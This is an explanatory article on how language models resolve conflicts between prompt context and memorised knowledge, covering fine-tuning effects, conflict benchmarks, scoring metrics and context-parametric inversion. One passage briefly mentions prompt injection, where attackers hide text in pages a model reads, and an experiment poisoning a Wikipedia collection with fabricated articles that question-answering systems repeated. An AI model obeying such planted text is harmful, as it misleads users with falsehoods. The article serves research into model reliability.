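# How training choices shape language model behaviour under knowledge conflicts

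## Two sources for an answer: the prompt and the model's memory

A large language model can answer a factual question using the text in its prompt or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights retain much of what the training documents contained. The two sources usually lead to the same answer. When they differ, the model's answer depends partly on how developers trained it.

In January 2026 a presidential decree moved the capital of Equatorial Guinea from Malabo to Ciudad de la Paz, as AFP reported in *E.Guinea relocates capital to 'city of peace'* (2026). If a model's training data stop in 2025, they will repeatedly name Malabo as the capital. If a user then pastes the AFP report into the prompt and asks for the capital, the report supports Ciudad de la Paz while the model's weights support Malabo.

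The pasted report is the *context*, the text that the user or the system supplies in the prompt for the model to use. Malabo is part of the model's *parametric knowledge*, or memory for short, which consists of the facts stored in its weights (also called parameters) during training. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the context and the model's memory support different answers, and *context reliance* is a model's tendency to give the context's answer when this happens. The same question asked without the report is *closed-book*.

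Closed-book questions also show whether a model remembers an answer that the prompt could conflict with. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They ran similar tests on other kinds of fact, including who wrote a given book. With a false statement in the prompt, some small models almost never gave the true author. But the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the authors correctly even without the false statement. Their wrong answers therefore don't show strong context reliance, because they had nothing in memory for the context to override.

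### Three kinds of conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), provides the usual classification. In a *context-memory conflict*, the kind just described, the prompt contradicts information stored in the model's weights. In an *inter-context conflict*, pieces of the context contradict each other, whatever the model remembers. For example, a prompt might include the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea* page, which places "the capital, Malabo" on Bioko and reports in the next sentence that a decree in 2026 made Ciudad de la Paz the official capital.

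An *intra-memory conflict* lies wholly in the weights and shows when a model gives different answers to rewordings of the same question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes it mainly to contradictory training data, and notes that additional context allows some control over context-memory conflicts, unlike intra-memory ones. Xu and colleagues also list random sampling of output text and later attempts to edit single facts in the weights as causes. A future model trained on decades of text about Malabo and a year or two of text about Ciudad de la Paz is likely to have this kind of conflict.

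The classification depends on the model as well as on the text. *ReCon* (2026) builds its test cases from ConflictBank, a collection that pairs each question with one correct passage and three conflicting ones, which reflect misinformation, change over time and words with several meanings. The model first answers the question closed-book, without any passages. For a context-memory case, it then receives either only conflicting passages, which oppose its memory, or only supporting passages, which correct it. The same passage can therefore create a conflict for one model and not for another. Xu and colleagues also report several studies in which models given contradictory passages favoured the one that agreed with their memory.

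### Retrieved passages and written-out reasoning

Users rarely paste documents into the prompt themselves. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search component finds passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Wu, Wu and Zou explain in *ClashEval* that RAG is used because a model cannot answer questions about recent events or non-public information from its training corpus.

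Search is imprecise, so the passages differ in worth. A *golden passage* is one from which a reader can derive the correct answer; for the question about Equatorial Guinea, the AFP report is golden. A *distractor* is a passage that does not support the answer. It may be random, such as a page on plant cells, or misleadingly close, such as a history of Malabo's harbour or an article on the capital of Guinea-Bissau. (Some work on knowledge conflicts, including that of Fouilhé and colleagues, uses the same word for the false answer itself, London in the Polish example.)

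A model can also write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before its final answer. For Equatorial Guinea, it might note that the question is about the present capital, that the passage dates from January 2026, and that the passage reports a change, before naming the city. The model continues from all the text so far, including its own steps, so the final answer can be affected if it quotes the passage or recalls Malabo in one of them.

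### What fine-tuning rewards

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. The model acquires most of its parametric knowledge at this stage. They then train it further on a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses, which is called *supervised fine-tuning*, or *instruction tuning* when the prompts are instructions.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, write out the quantity that this training minimises. For an instruction $i$, a context $c$ and a response $r$ made of tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$, the loss is

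$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{examples}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl(-\log p_k\bigr), \qquad p_k = P_\theta(t_k \mid i, c, t_{<k})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the response. $p_k$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next response token given the instruction, the context and the response so far. A correct token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model assigns it probability 0.9, and about 2.30 if the model assigns it 0.1. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss. For examples without a document, the formula is the same with $c$ left out.

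The loss is summed over the response tokens only. The context affects the loss by helping the model predict those tokens, and the loss has no term for whether the model used the document or its memory. If both supply the right answer, the model can achieve the same low loss by using either.

A deliberately crude calculation makes this exact. Suppose the probability of the target answer $y$ is a blend of what the model would assign by reading the context and what it would assign by recall, with weight $w$ on reading:

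$$P(y) = w\,P_{\text{ctx}}(y) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{mem}}(y)$$

Real networks do not keep the two sources this separate, but the blend is enough to show the direction of the training signal. The loss on the answer is $-\log P(y)$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\bigl[-\log P(y)\bigr] = -\,\frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y) - P_{\text{mem}}(y)}{P(y)}$$

Suppose the document names Bangkok as the capital of Thailand, and the target answer is Bangkok. If reading and recall each give Bangkok a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 at every value of $w$, so the derivative is zero and the example provides no information about which source to use. If recall gives Bangkok a probability of 0.99 and reading gives it 0.9, the loss falls as $w$ decreases. Training on this reading-comprehension example then slightly reduces the model's reliance on the document.

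If the document and the target both name Chiang Mai instead, an example that Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, recall gives that answer a probability of perhaps 0.01. Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.9 then cuts the loss from 0.79 to 0.21, so the training signal towards the context is strong. A document can have this effect without being false, if the model cannot recall the answer. Goyal and colleagues contrast a passage about Einstein playing the violin, where a model could answer from memory, with one about an unknown Emmy who plays the violin, where it could not. Their account of instruction tuning depends on the proportion of these two kinds of example and on when each dominates the training. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) draws the practical conclusion that fine-tuning on many answers the model already knows reinforces its memory, even when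 the aim is a system that uses retrieved text.

### When the context should win

Much of the research treats low context reliance as a defect, and often it is one. Facts can change after training. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and Fouilhé and colleagues use this example to show why a statement in the prompt should usually override an older memory. Other information, such as a company's current price list or a patient's record, was never in the training data. Some cases don't involve facts. Goyal and colleagues include a test in which the user asks for a phrase ending in "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". A model that completes it with "fonder" has recited the proverb and ignored the request.

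Context can also be wrong, and a model can then err by following it. Wu and colleagues took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, altered the answer in the accompanying document by small or large amounts, and tested six models from 2024. When the document was wrong but the model had answered correctly without it, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, the six models kept their own wrong answers in 4% to 7% of cases. Given one document at a time, these models followed a wrong document far more often than they ignored a correct one.

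Newer models also readily adopt false statements from the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed a single false sentence, such as one giving the wrong director for a film, before a question on the same point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Not all of this is necessarily error, since a bare sentence followed by a question reads much like a premise that the user wants the model to accept. The wording of the request also made a large difference. The five models in the study nearly always gave the document's answer when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still gave the document's answer in between 6% and 71% of cases, depending on the model. The upper end of that range is a clear failure, since the user had said which source to use.

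An irrelevant passage can do harm as well. Jeripity Venkata reports a finding by Cheng and colleagues that adding a passage led six models to abandon their closed-book answers in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. Some passages are meant to deceive. In prompt injection, an attacker hides text in a web page or document that a model will later read. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added fabricated articles to a Wikipedia collection, and question-answering systems repeated the falsehoods.

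An update and a falsehood can look alike, which makes these conflicts hard to resolve. In one of the test passages that Goyal and colleagues use, an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. This is a *counterfactual context*, text written or edited to support an answer other than the known fact. Apart from its date, it has the same form as AFP's true report, in which a government also moves its capital for a stated reason. A model that always follows the context will be right about Equatorial Guinea, but it will also repeat any false claim about Afghanistan. Always following memory prevents that error but leaves the model's answers permanently out of date. Xu and colleagues therefore call blind faithfulness to either source undesirable, and observe that existing remedies have contradictory goals because they do not separate outdated memory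 from false context.

Li and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, want a model to follow the context when it is relevant to the task and its memory when it is not. This rule deals with distractors but not with relevant passages that are false. *Task Matters* (2025) argues that the balance should vary with the task, having found that blindly following the context can be particularly harmful when one model grades another's output. A model might also weigh how plausible the passage is against how sure it is of its own answer. Wu and colleagues found that models already do this to some extent. The models adopted a document's value less often when it was further from the truth or when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer.

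*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) summarises tests on facts that never change, facts that change over time and disputed facts. Manipulated passages swayed models more easily on the unchanging facts than on the changeable ones, which is roughly the reverse of what a user would want.

A model could also give both answers. Xu and colleagues describe DisentQA, a method that trains a model to give one answer from the context and one from memory. For Equatorial Guinea, a two-part answer is arguably best because, according to the World Bank, the ministries still operate from both Malabo and Bata, a city on the mainland.

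High context reliance is therefore desirable in some settings and dangerous in others. Experimenters still tend to count the context's answer as correct, because when the passage contains an invented fact, they can tell which source the model used. These scores measure which source the model used, not how truthful it is. They also do not measure how often conflicts arise in practice. Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in the passages that search systems retrieve.

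### Which training choices could matter

Released models show that training after pretraining can shift the balance between the prompt and memory. Averaged over six kinds of fact, Fouilhé and colleagues found that the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3 gave the remembered answer 21 percentage points more often than the pretrained versions, while the Reasoning versions gave it 5 points less often. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, post-training lowered the rate of remembered answers by 13 points. But developers change many things at once between a pretrained model and its release, so these differences cannot identify a cause. Controlled fine-tuning experiments vary fewer ingredients at a time. For almost every ingredient, there are reasonable arguments both that it should favour the prompt and that it should favour memory.

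One source is the supporting document in the prompt. Attaching a document to each training example may teach the model to rely on the prompt, but not necessarily if the model already remembers the answer. Examples without documents train recall. They might teach the model to answer from memory even when a document is present, or they might only preserve its ability to answer when search finds nothing.

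Training with distractors forces the model to choose among passages, which could teach it to read more closely. It could equally teach the model that passages are often useless and that its memory is safer to rely on. Goyal and colleagues cite one training procedure meant to make models answer from parametric knowledge when the context may be noisy.

The order of the passages matters because models are sensitive to position. *MillStone* (2025) cites tests on ConflictBank in which larger models favoured later pieces of evidence. If the golden passage is always in the same position during training, a model can learn to rely on that position instead of the content. Shuffling the passages prevents this but also makes the context harder to use. If the model can produce the same answer more easily from memory, training may reduce the loss fastest by teaching it to do so.

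Training on written-out reasoning might make a model's answers depend more on the passage in the prompt, since the reasoning can quote the passage before the answer appears. But the reasoning can also introduce facts from the model's memory, and with enough steps the model can end up rejecting a passage that contradicts them. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger "teacher" model. If the teacher could already answer the questions from memory, its reasoning may show the smaller model how to reach a conclusion but not how to rely on a document.

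Training on counterfactual documents is the most direct way to make a model rely on its context. The model's memory gives the target answer almost no probability, so the model can reduce its loss by using the document. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* adds such examples to its training data for this reason. The model may still learn something narrower than the trainers intended, such as copying only from passages in one particular style, or something broader, such as copying from any passage, including a planted one. It may also memorise the false answers, which would change what it remembers without making it rely more on context.

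## How question-answering benchmarks measure reliance on context

To see whether a training choice has changed a model's reliance on context, researchers need questions for which the prompt and the model's memory lead to different answers. Ordinary question-answering benchmarks contain few of these. Natural Questions pairs Google search queries with Wikipedia pages, TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with supporting documents, and HotpotQA has questions that combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Models see a great deal of Wikipedia in pretraining, so the passage and the model's memory often agree, and a correct answer could have come from either.

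Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, notes that final-answer accuracy combines several cases that need different diagnoses. A model can answer correctly from memory without using the passage, and it can answer wrongly with the required passage in its prompt. Results from *PAIRS* (2025), a system that retrieves passages for some questions and answers the rest from memory, show that passages may contribute little to a good score. Across six benchmarks, including the three above, the system averaged 50.5% on the questions it answered from memory. When the researchers forced it to retrieve passages for the same questions, the score rose to 53.5%. An evaluator who saw only the second score could not tell that the passages had added three points.

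One way to measure whether a model relies on context is to ask it the same questions with and without the relevant text. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) does this with questions about Mexican regulations. Its ten models answered 97% to 100% of the questions correctly with the text and 16% to 36% without it, so memory alone cannot explain the high scores. But when a model answers a question correctly both times, the comparison cannot show whether it used the text or its memory. To test those questions, researchers have to make the text contradict what the model remembers.

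### Building a conflict test

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced *entity substitution*, an automated way to measure reliance on context. They selected questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or location, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage that supported it. For example, for a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the American declaration of war. If the model still answers "Germany", it has apparently ignored the passage.

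In their main experiments, they replaced the answer in a passage with a random answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. They trained models on Natural Questions or on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, and tested them on altered passages from both. NQ-Swap, a conflict test that later studies use, comes from this work. The version in *FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has 8,000 questions.

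A conflict also requires that the model remember the original answer. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the unaltered passage, but a model can pass that check just by reading the answer in the passage. Many later tests first ask the question closed-book, without the passage. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) keeps only questions that all its models answer correctly from memory, and asks each one repeatedly to help exclude lucky guesses.

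The closed-book check can change the results considerably. In the test of false one-sentence statements, Jeripity Venkata counted all 450 questions, although the five models had answered only 40% to 62% of them correctly without a document. When the prompt also reminded the models of their earlier answers, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false statement for 83% of the questions it had got wrong closed-book and 57% of those it had got right. For the other four models, the difference was under five points. Facts that a model does not know can inflate its apparent reliance on context, as in the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues.

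If researchers select questions by checking each model's memory separately, as in *ReCon*, each model gets a different set of questions. Keeping only the questions that every model answers correctly from memory solves this, but it probably favours famous facts, which are harder for context to override. When Llama had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, it switched to a contradicting statement for 85% of the most obscure subjects in Jeripity Venkata's sample and 54% of the most popular ones. Fine-tuning can also change what a model remembers, so a question that passes the closed-book check before training may fail it afterwards.

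### Scoring the answers

The simplest scoring rule is *exact match*, which accepts an answer only if it matches the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalisation, punctuation and articles. Many studies also report *F1*, which gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the altered passage states that New Amsterdam defeated the Bay of Pigs invasion, so the reference answer is "New Amsterdam", and the model answers "Amsterdam". The exact-match score is 0. Every word in the model's answer appears in the reference (precision 1), but the answer contains only half of the reference's words (recall 0.5), so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

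In a conflict test the scorer compares each answer with two references, the substitute in the passage and the original. Let $p_s$ be the share of altered questions on which the model gives the substitute and $p_o$ the share on which it gives the original. Then $p_s$ is the *counterfactual accuracy* and $p_o$ the *parametric accuracy*. The two need not add up to 100%, because the model can also give some third answer. Longpre and colleagues combine them in the *memorisation ratio*:

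$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither source, so two very different models can have the same ratio. Here are two invented models, each with 100 altered questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the context | 50 | 20 |
| Remembered answers | 30 | 12 |
| Other answers | 20 | 68 |
| Counterfactual accuracy | 50% | 20% |
| Parametric accuracy | 30% | 12% |
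| Memorisation ratio | 30/80 = 37.5% | 12/32 = 37.5% |

If model B were model A after fine-tuning, it would give the context's answer less than half as often as before, and most of its answers would match neither source. The ratio would not show this change, and parametric accuracy alone would make the model look less dependent on memory. Comparing training methods therefore requires both $p_s$ and $p_o$.

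A *contextual reliance rate* is the number of answers from the context divided by the number of questions, but its value depends on which questions are counted. If all questions are counted, the rate equals counterfactual accuracy, and model A scores 50%. If only questions where the model gave one of the two expected answers are counted, the rate is $1 - M_R$, and both models score 62.5%. Yu and colleagues report *context fidelity*, the exact-match rate on prompts with a conflicting passage, which corresponds to counterfactual accuracy. On NQ-Swap, it was between 67% and 75% for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) uses a related metric, bypass, to measure how a model responds when the decisive evidence changes.

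The "other" answers need some inspection too. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of them from their main substitution test. Nearly half (47.5%) were inventions that did not appear in the passage, and 17.5% were irrelevant phrases copied from it. But 12.5% were variants of the substitute, and 7.5% were variants of the original, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros. If the same proportions held for model B, 8.5 of its 68 other answers would really belong to the context and 5.1 to memory. Its counterfactual accuracy would be 28.5% instead of 20%. (The memorisation ratio would stay at 37.5%, but only because these misclassified answers happen to divide in the same proportion as the rest.)

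Some models also respond cautiously, giving neither the context's answer nor their own. DeepSeek V3 did this, by hedging or otherwise, in 25.5% of Jeripity Venkata's trials in which it had committed to an answer beforehand. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) treats declining to answer as correct when the passage contains a false answer. It replaces answers in golden passages from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, much as Longpre and colleagues do, but counts the context's answer as an error. A model that often declines to answer can therefore score well on this test even though its counterfactual accuracy would be low.

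### Swapped names and fluent passages

A swapped name often doesn't fit the text around it. The sentence about Taiwan still has the war starting in 1914 and the American declaration following in 1917, which are the dates for the war with Germany. Xie and colleagues (2024), who created the ConflictQA benchmark, instead gave models fluent passages written to support the false answer. The story of the Afghan government moving to Herat is another such passage. It comes from CF_World_Facts, one of three tests by Goyal and colleagues. The other two are CF_Bio and CF_Quotes.

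The two methods seem to give opposite results. According to Jeripity Venkata, the models in Longpre and colleagues' study kept their remembered answers about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found that models adopted the context's answer about 96% of the time when it was the only evidence. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how coherent the evidence is. In this account, when an entity is swapped, the rest of the passage still fits the original entity, and the model can detect the mismatch. A passage written from scratch has no such mismatch, so the model accepts it.

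The explanation is plausible, but the comparison behind it is loose. The stated gap of 49 points is the difference between a rate of following context and a rate of keeping to memory. If models kept to memory 47% of the time, they followed the context at most 53% of the time, so the gap in context-following is at least 43 points, which is still large. The 47% is harder to interpret because Longpre and colleagues' results vary so much. Their models returned the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions and up to 75% after training on NewsQA.

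The memorisation ratio depends heavily on what the model saw in fine-tuning. For one model trained on Natural Questions, it was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and only 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. Much of the "memory" in this study was thus acquired while the model was learning to answer questions. On the first two groups of questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for a T5 model (a Google text generator) with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

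Reliance on context also depends on how a model learns to use passages. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 with one retrieved passage per question. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) used the same ratio to test a reader trained with several passages per question, and found that the ratio stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. That model also faced substituted answers, so clumsy substitution alone does not make a model keep giving its memorized answers. Jeripity Venkata attributes the low ratios to the volume of evidence, 50 to 100 passages, which outweighs what the model has memorized.

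Longpre and colleagues' study contains some evidence that implausible text encourages a model to use its memory. In one variant, they replaced answers with entities of the wrong type. When they replaced a date or number with a name, the model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. But when the original answer was a name, the model was more likely to accept the replacement, even a nonsensical one.

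None of this evidence isolates the effect of fluency. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the new experiments used bare false sentences and so did not vary it. Yu and colleagues come somewhat closer, testing the same models on NQ-Swap and on passages in which GPT-4 had rewritten the part containing the answer. Llama 2 7B followed the context on 67% of the NQ-Swap questions. With rewritten passages, it did so on 61% of questions from PopQA (a set of questions about entities of varying popularity) and 58% of those from TriviaQA. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 75%, 78% and 76%. The models did not follow the rewritten passages consistently more often, but this comparison does not isolate fluency either, because the questions differed, GPT-4 kept the original sentence form, and Yu and colleagues had selected PopQA and TriviaQA questions on which the models had strong memories. A proper test of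 the coherence explanation would show one model both kinds of passage for the same questions, with the same false answers.

Jeripity Venkata has better evidence for another part of the framework, how the prompt sets up the conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 adopted nearly all the false statements when these came alone, but 85.1% and 84.0% when the models had already given their own answers in an earlier turn. Telling GPT-5.5 its previous answer within a single prompt left the rate at 98.2%. The questions and false statements were almost the same throughout, so the structure of the conversation can change a score by 14 points.

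Instructions in the prompt can also affect how much a model appears to rely on context. *FutureBench* (2026), a knowledge-conflict benchmark that can be updated with new material, includes one prompt telling the model to prefer the context over its own knowledge and another telling it to check first whether the context is reliable. With the first prompt, a high score reflects instruction-following as well as any default preference for the context. A comparison of two training methods should therefore use the same wording for both models, and preferably more than one wording, because fine-tuning may also change how well a model follows instructions.

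### Errors from passages, answer formats and judges

Entity substitution can leave traces of the original answer. A program that replaces "Germany" may miss "German submarines" or "Berlin" later in the passage. The text then partly supports both answers, which turns the context-memory conflict into an inter-context conflict. If a model infers "Germany" from those traces, it has used the passage, but the scorer will count the answer as recalled from memory.

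Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind by hand to check the quality of their passages. In their main test, 84% of the substitutes read naturally. When the graders looked for the answer in the altered passage, they chose the substitute in 82% of cases, compared with 91% for the original answer in the unaltered text. Even an attentive human reader would therefore not reach 100% counterfactual accuracy on these passages, so a model that scores 75% may be closer to the practical ceiling than it seems.

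The way a model produces answers can build in a preference for the passage. Longpre and colleagues also tested an *extractive* model, which can only copy a phrase from the passage. Its memorisation ratio was negligible, as expected, since the original answer was no longer there to copy. But on questions it had answered correctly before the substitution, it gave neither the original nor the substitute answer at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on NewsQA. The conflict still disrupted the model's answers, although the memorisation ratio barely reflected this.

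Multiple-choice questions avoid disputes over wording. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* converts questions from ConflictQA, FaithEval and its own benchmark into this form. FaithEval, by Ming and colleagues, tests whether models follow the context under controlled changes to the evidence. The options for each question include the remembered answer and the false answer that the passage supports. A model may notice that the passage contradicts what it knows and still choose the passage's answer. The chosen letter can't show this, so the researchers also have another model check whether the first model's explanation or reasoning mentions the conflict.

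On yes-or-no questions, a model that defaults to one answer can appear to rely on the context. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed more and more of the evidence from biomedical questions and found that models increasingly answered "yes". On questions whose correct answer was "yes", accuracy stayed at 97% to 100% regardless of how much evidence remained. If the altered passages in a conflict test mostly supported "yes", such a model would appear to follow them closely even if it ignored them. Using equal numbers of passages that support "yes" and "no" would reveal this bias.

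Because exact match rejects many valid rewordings, researchers often have a language model judge the answers. *Task Matters* found that conflicts between the context and what the judge learned in training can distort its grading. If it learned that America fought Germany, it may mark "Taiwan" as wrong even though the test counts it as the context's answer, or accept "Germany" as correct. Such errors are less likely if the judge only has to decide whether an answer means the same as a given reference. A check against human graders should still look at remembered and counterfactual answers separately, since a bias towards true statements would favour the remembered ones.

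### When the test questions are in the training data

Benchmark contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data, is a growing problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models without instruction tuning) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. Researchers who fine-tune such a model cannot assume that it starts with no memory of the test questions and answers.

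The effect of contamination on a conflict test depends on which version of the data leaked. If the original questions and answers were in the training data, the model will recall those answers unusually well, and may follow a contradicting passage less often than it would for a fact that was mentioned only briefly in training. If the altered version leaked, the test may instead overstate reliance on context, because the model may have memorised "Taiwan" as the expected answer and the scorer will count that recall as use of the passage. Asking the altered question without its passage can reveal this, since an uncontaminated model should almost never produce the substitute answer.

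*LastingBench* (2025) applies a similar check to HotpotQA and other benchmarks. It removes the context and rephrases the questions to detect memorised answers, then rewrites the key evidence to support a different answer, changing "Dubai" to "Mars" in one example. Using new questions is another defence against memorised answers. *NeoQA* (2025) reports that models were less accurate on more recent weekly news quizzes, probably because their memory was less useful. The paper acknowledges that its experiment cannot rule out the possibility that the newer questions were also harder.

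### Invented documents and added distractors

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do worse on altered text because their memory overrides the context. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions for each. They then produced ten fictitious versions of every document, replacing its people, places, dates and numbers throughout. Rules kept the new text coherent. For instance, if a place changed its name, the word for its inhabitants changed too, and the numbers of dead and injured still added up to the total number of casualties. An AI agent drafted the material and 15 people reviewed it, correcting almost half of the question-answer pairs.

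On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious documents. The original factual answer made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of each model's failures on these questions, including about 2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 325 failures. Familiar content evidently helps models reason about a document, but mostly not by letting them recall the answer.

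This percentage is not comparable with a memorisation ratio, because its denominator contains only failures, while the memorisation ratio also counts cases where the model correctly gave the context's answer. The questions also differ. Longpre and colleagues still ask about real entities, such as the United States and the First World War, which encourages the model to give the remembered answer. Questions about a fully fictitious document refer to invented entities, so they contain fewer cues to the original facts. The low percentage is therefore not evidence that models rarely answer from memory in a test like NQ-Swap.

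Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the entities, mixing real and invented ones. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose towards half, then partly recovered as the document became wholly fictitious. This suggests that contradictions about familiar things cause difficulty beyond that of unfamiliarity alone. The researchers scored answers by exact match first, then used a model to judge the rest. The judge agreed with human graders on all 200 examples checked. The scoring is less open to judge bias than in most such studies, because a judge model is unlikely to have learned anything about an invented person.

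*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) combines conflicts with distractors. It starts from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps, or *hops*. One question asks who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, and a model correctly answered "Mike Medavoy" without seeing any passages. To prevent models from answering from memory, Yun and colleagues use a language model to replace the answer at every step with an invented one and rewrite the supporting passages to match, leaving the question unchanged. They then add misleading chains of evidence, four for a four-step question. Each chain departs from the correct one at a different step and offers entities of the right type, so a model cannot succeed by picking the only person or county in the text.

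Replacing the factual passages with counterfactual ones lowered exact-match scores, and adding distractors lowered them further. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 35.0% to 24.8% and then 19.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 59.1% to 50.9% and then 47.7%. The size of the distractors' effect on Gemini is uncertain, because the paper's main comparison gives 44.3% for what should be the same final setting. That 3.5-point discrepancy is larger than the 3.1-point effect itself. Scores were also lowest on four-step questions, but these have both more reasoning steps and more distractors, so the two effects are hard to separate.

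Both models scored zero without the passages, which confirms that they could not have recalled the invented answers. They may not have remembered the original answers either, so some questions may involve no conflict. Yun and colleagues attribute the drop on counterfactual passages to the difficulty of overriding memorised facts. Their scores don't show how often the models' wrong answers were the original ones, and such answers were rare on MemoReason. Some of the drop may instead have come from unfamiliar names or flaws in the rewritten passages.

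## Ordinary instruction tuning: reliance on context rises, then falls

Researchers usually run a conflict test once, on a finished model. In their ICLR 2025 paper, Goyal and colleagues ran theirs every 50 steps during instruction tuning. Context reliance rose at first, as one would hope, then fell as training continued, even though scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving. The researchers call this pattern *context-parametric inversion* and trace it to training examples whose documents the model doesn't need.

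### Testing models during training

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, pretrained models with about 7 billion parameters each, on TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca, which are public collections of instructions with good responses. They plotted curves for six of the nine pairings of model and dataset. Most runs used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices instead of the original weights. Training all the weights of Llama2-7B on TULU produced the same rise and fall in reliance on context, so LoRA did not cause it.

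At each check, the models answered questions from the three conflict sets. CF_World_Facts contains passages like the one about Herat. CF_Bio contains passages that credit famous works to the wrong people, such as one in which Enrico Fermi comes from Vinci and paints the Mona Lisa. CF_Quotes, an existing test also known as Memo Trap, has no passages, only requests like the one for a phrase ending in "heavy", where the instruction conflicts with a memorised phrase.

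Some of the passages still contain the original answer, as can happen with entity substitution. One first gives Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as the trigger for the Gulf War, then states that Iraq actually invaded Qatar. Such flaws affect how high the scores are more than how they change during training, because the passages stay the same throughout.

The researchers tracked general progress by averaging scores on four standard benchmarks: GSM8k (school mathematics), MMLU (factual knowledge), ARC-Challenge (reasoning) and SQuAD (questions about a passage that contains the answer word for word).

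On CF_World_Facts, counterfactual accuracy rose from 40% to almost 90% early in fine-tuning and then declined, while the benchmark average continued to rise. A developer who used that average to decide when to stop would train past the peak. Comparing only the pretrained and final models could also miss the peak, since a score that rose from 40% to 90% and then fell to 60%, for example, would look like a 20-point improvement.

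Llama2-7B showed a similar decline when the researchers added "Answer the question based on the input context only" to the prompt, so the models were not simply unsure which source the user wanted.

### Overfitting, overlapping facts and missing documents

Goyal and colleagues found that the decline begins early in training, before scores on standard benchmarks have peaked. This is evidence against overfitting, in which a model that trains too long on one dataset can get better at that dataset and worse at everything else. The benchmarks are only a partial check because none of them contains a conflict, but they do show that the model was not losing its general abilities.

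Learning the tested facts during fine-tuning could also make a model rely less on context. If Alpaca teaches the model that Paris is the capital of France, the model may be less likely to follow a passage that names Lyon. To check whether this explained the fall, the researchers removed the roughly 5% of Alpaca's examples that mention a country or its capital, retrained Llama2-7B and tested it on questions about capitals. Counterfactual accuracy still rose and then fell, so the model was becoming more inclined to answer from memory in general, including on facts it had not seen in fine-tuning.

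Context reliance still rises and then falls when every training example includes a text, so a shortage of such examples does not seem to explain the fall. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include an input text, and many of the rest ask for facts from memory. Goyal and colleagues trained on that 30% alone and saw the same rise and fall. They saw it again when they trained on SQuAD, where every example has a passage containing the answer.

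### Examples that need the document

The SQuAD result makes sense if many of the passages repeat what the model already knows. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a question about which country Lionel Messi plays for, with an overview of his career attached. A pretrained model can answer this without the overview, so they call the example *non-context-critical*. In a *context-critical* example, the model needs the document for the whole answer. If the prompt contains a table of scores and asks for the top five players, the model can't produce the right list from its knowledge of football.

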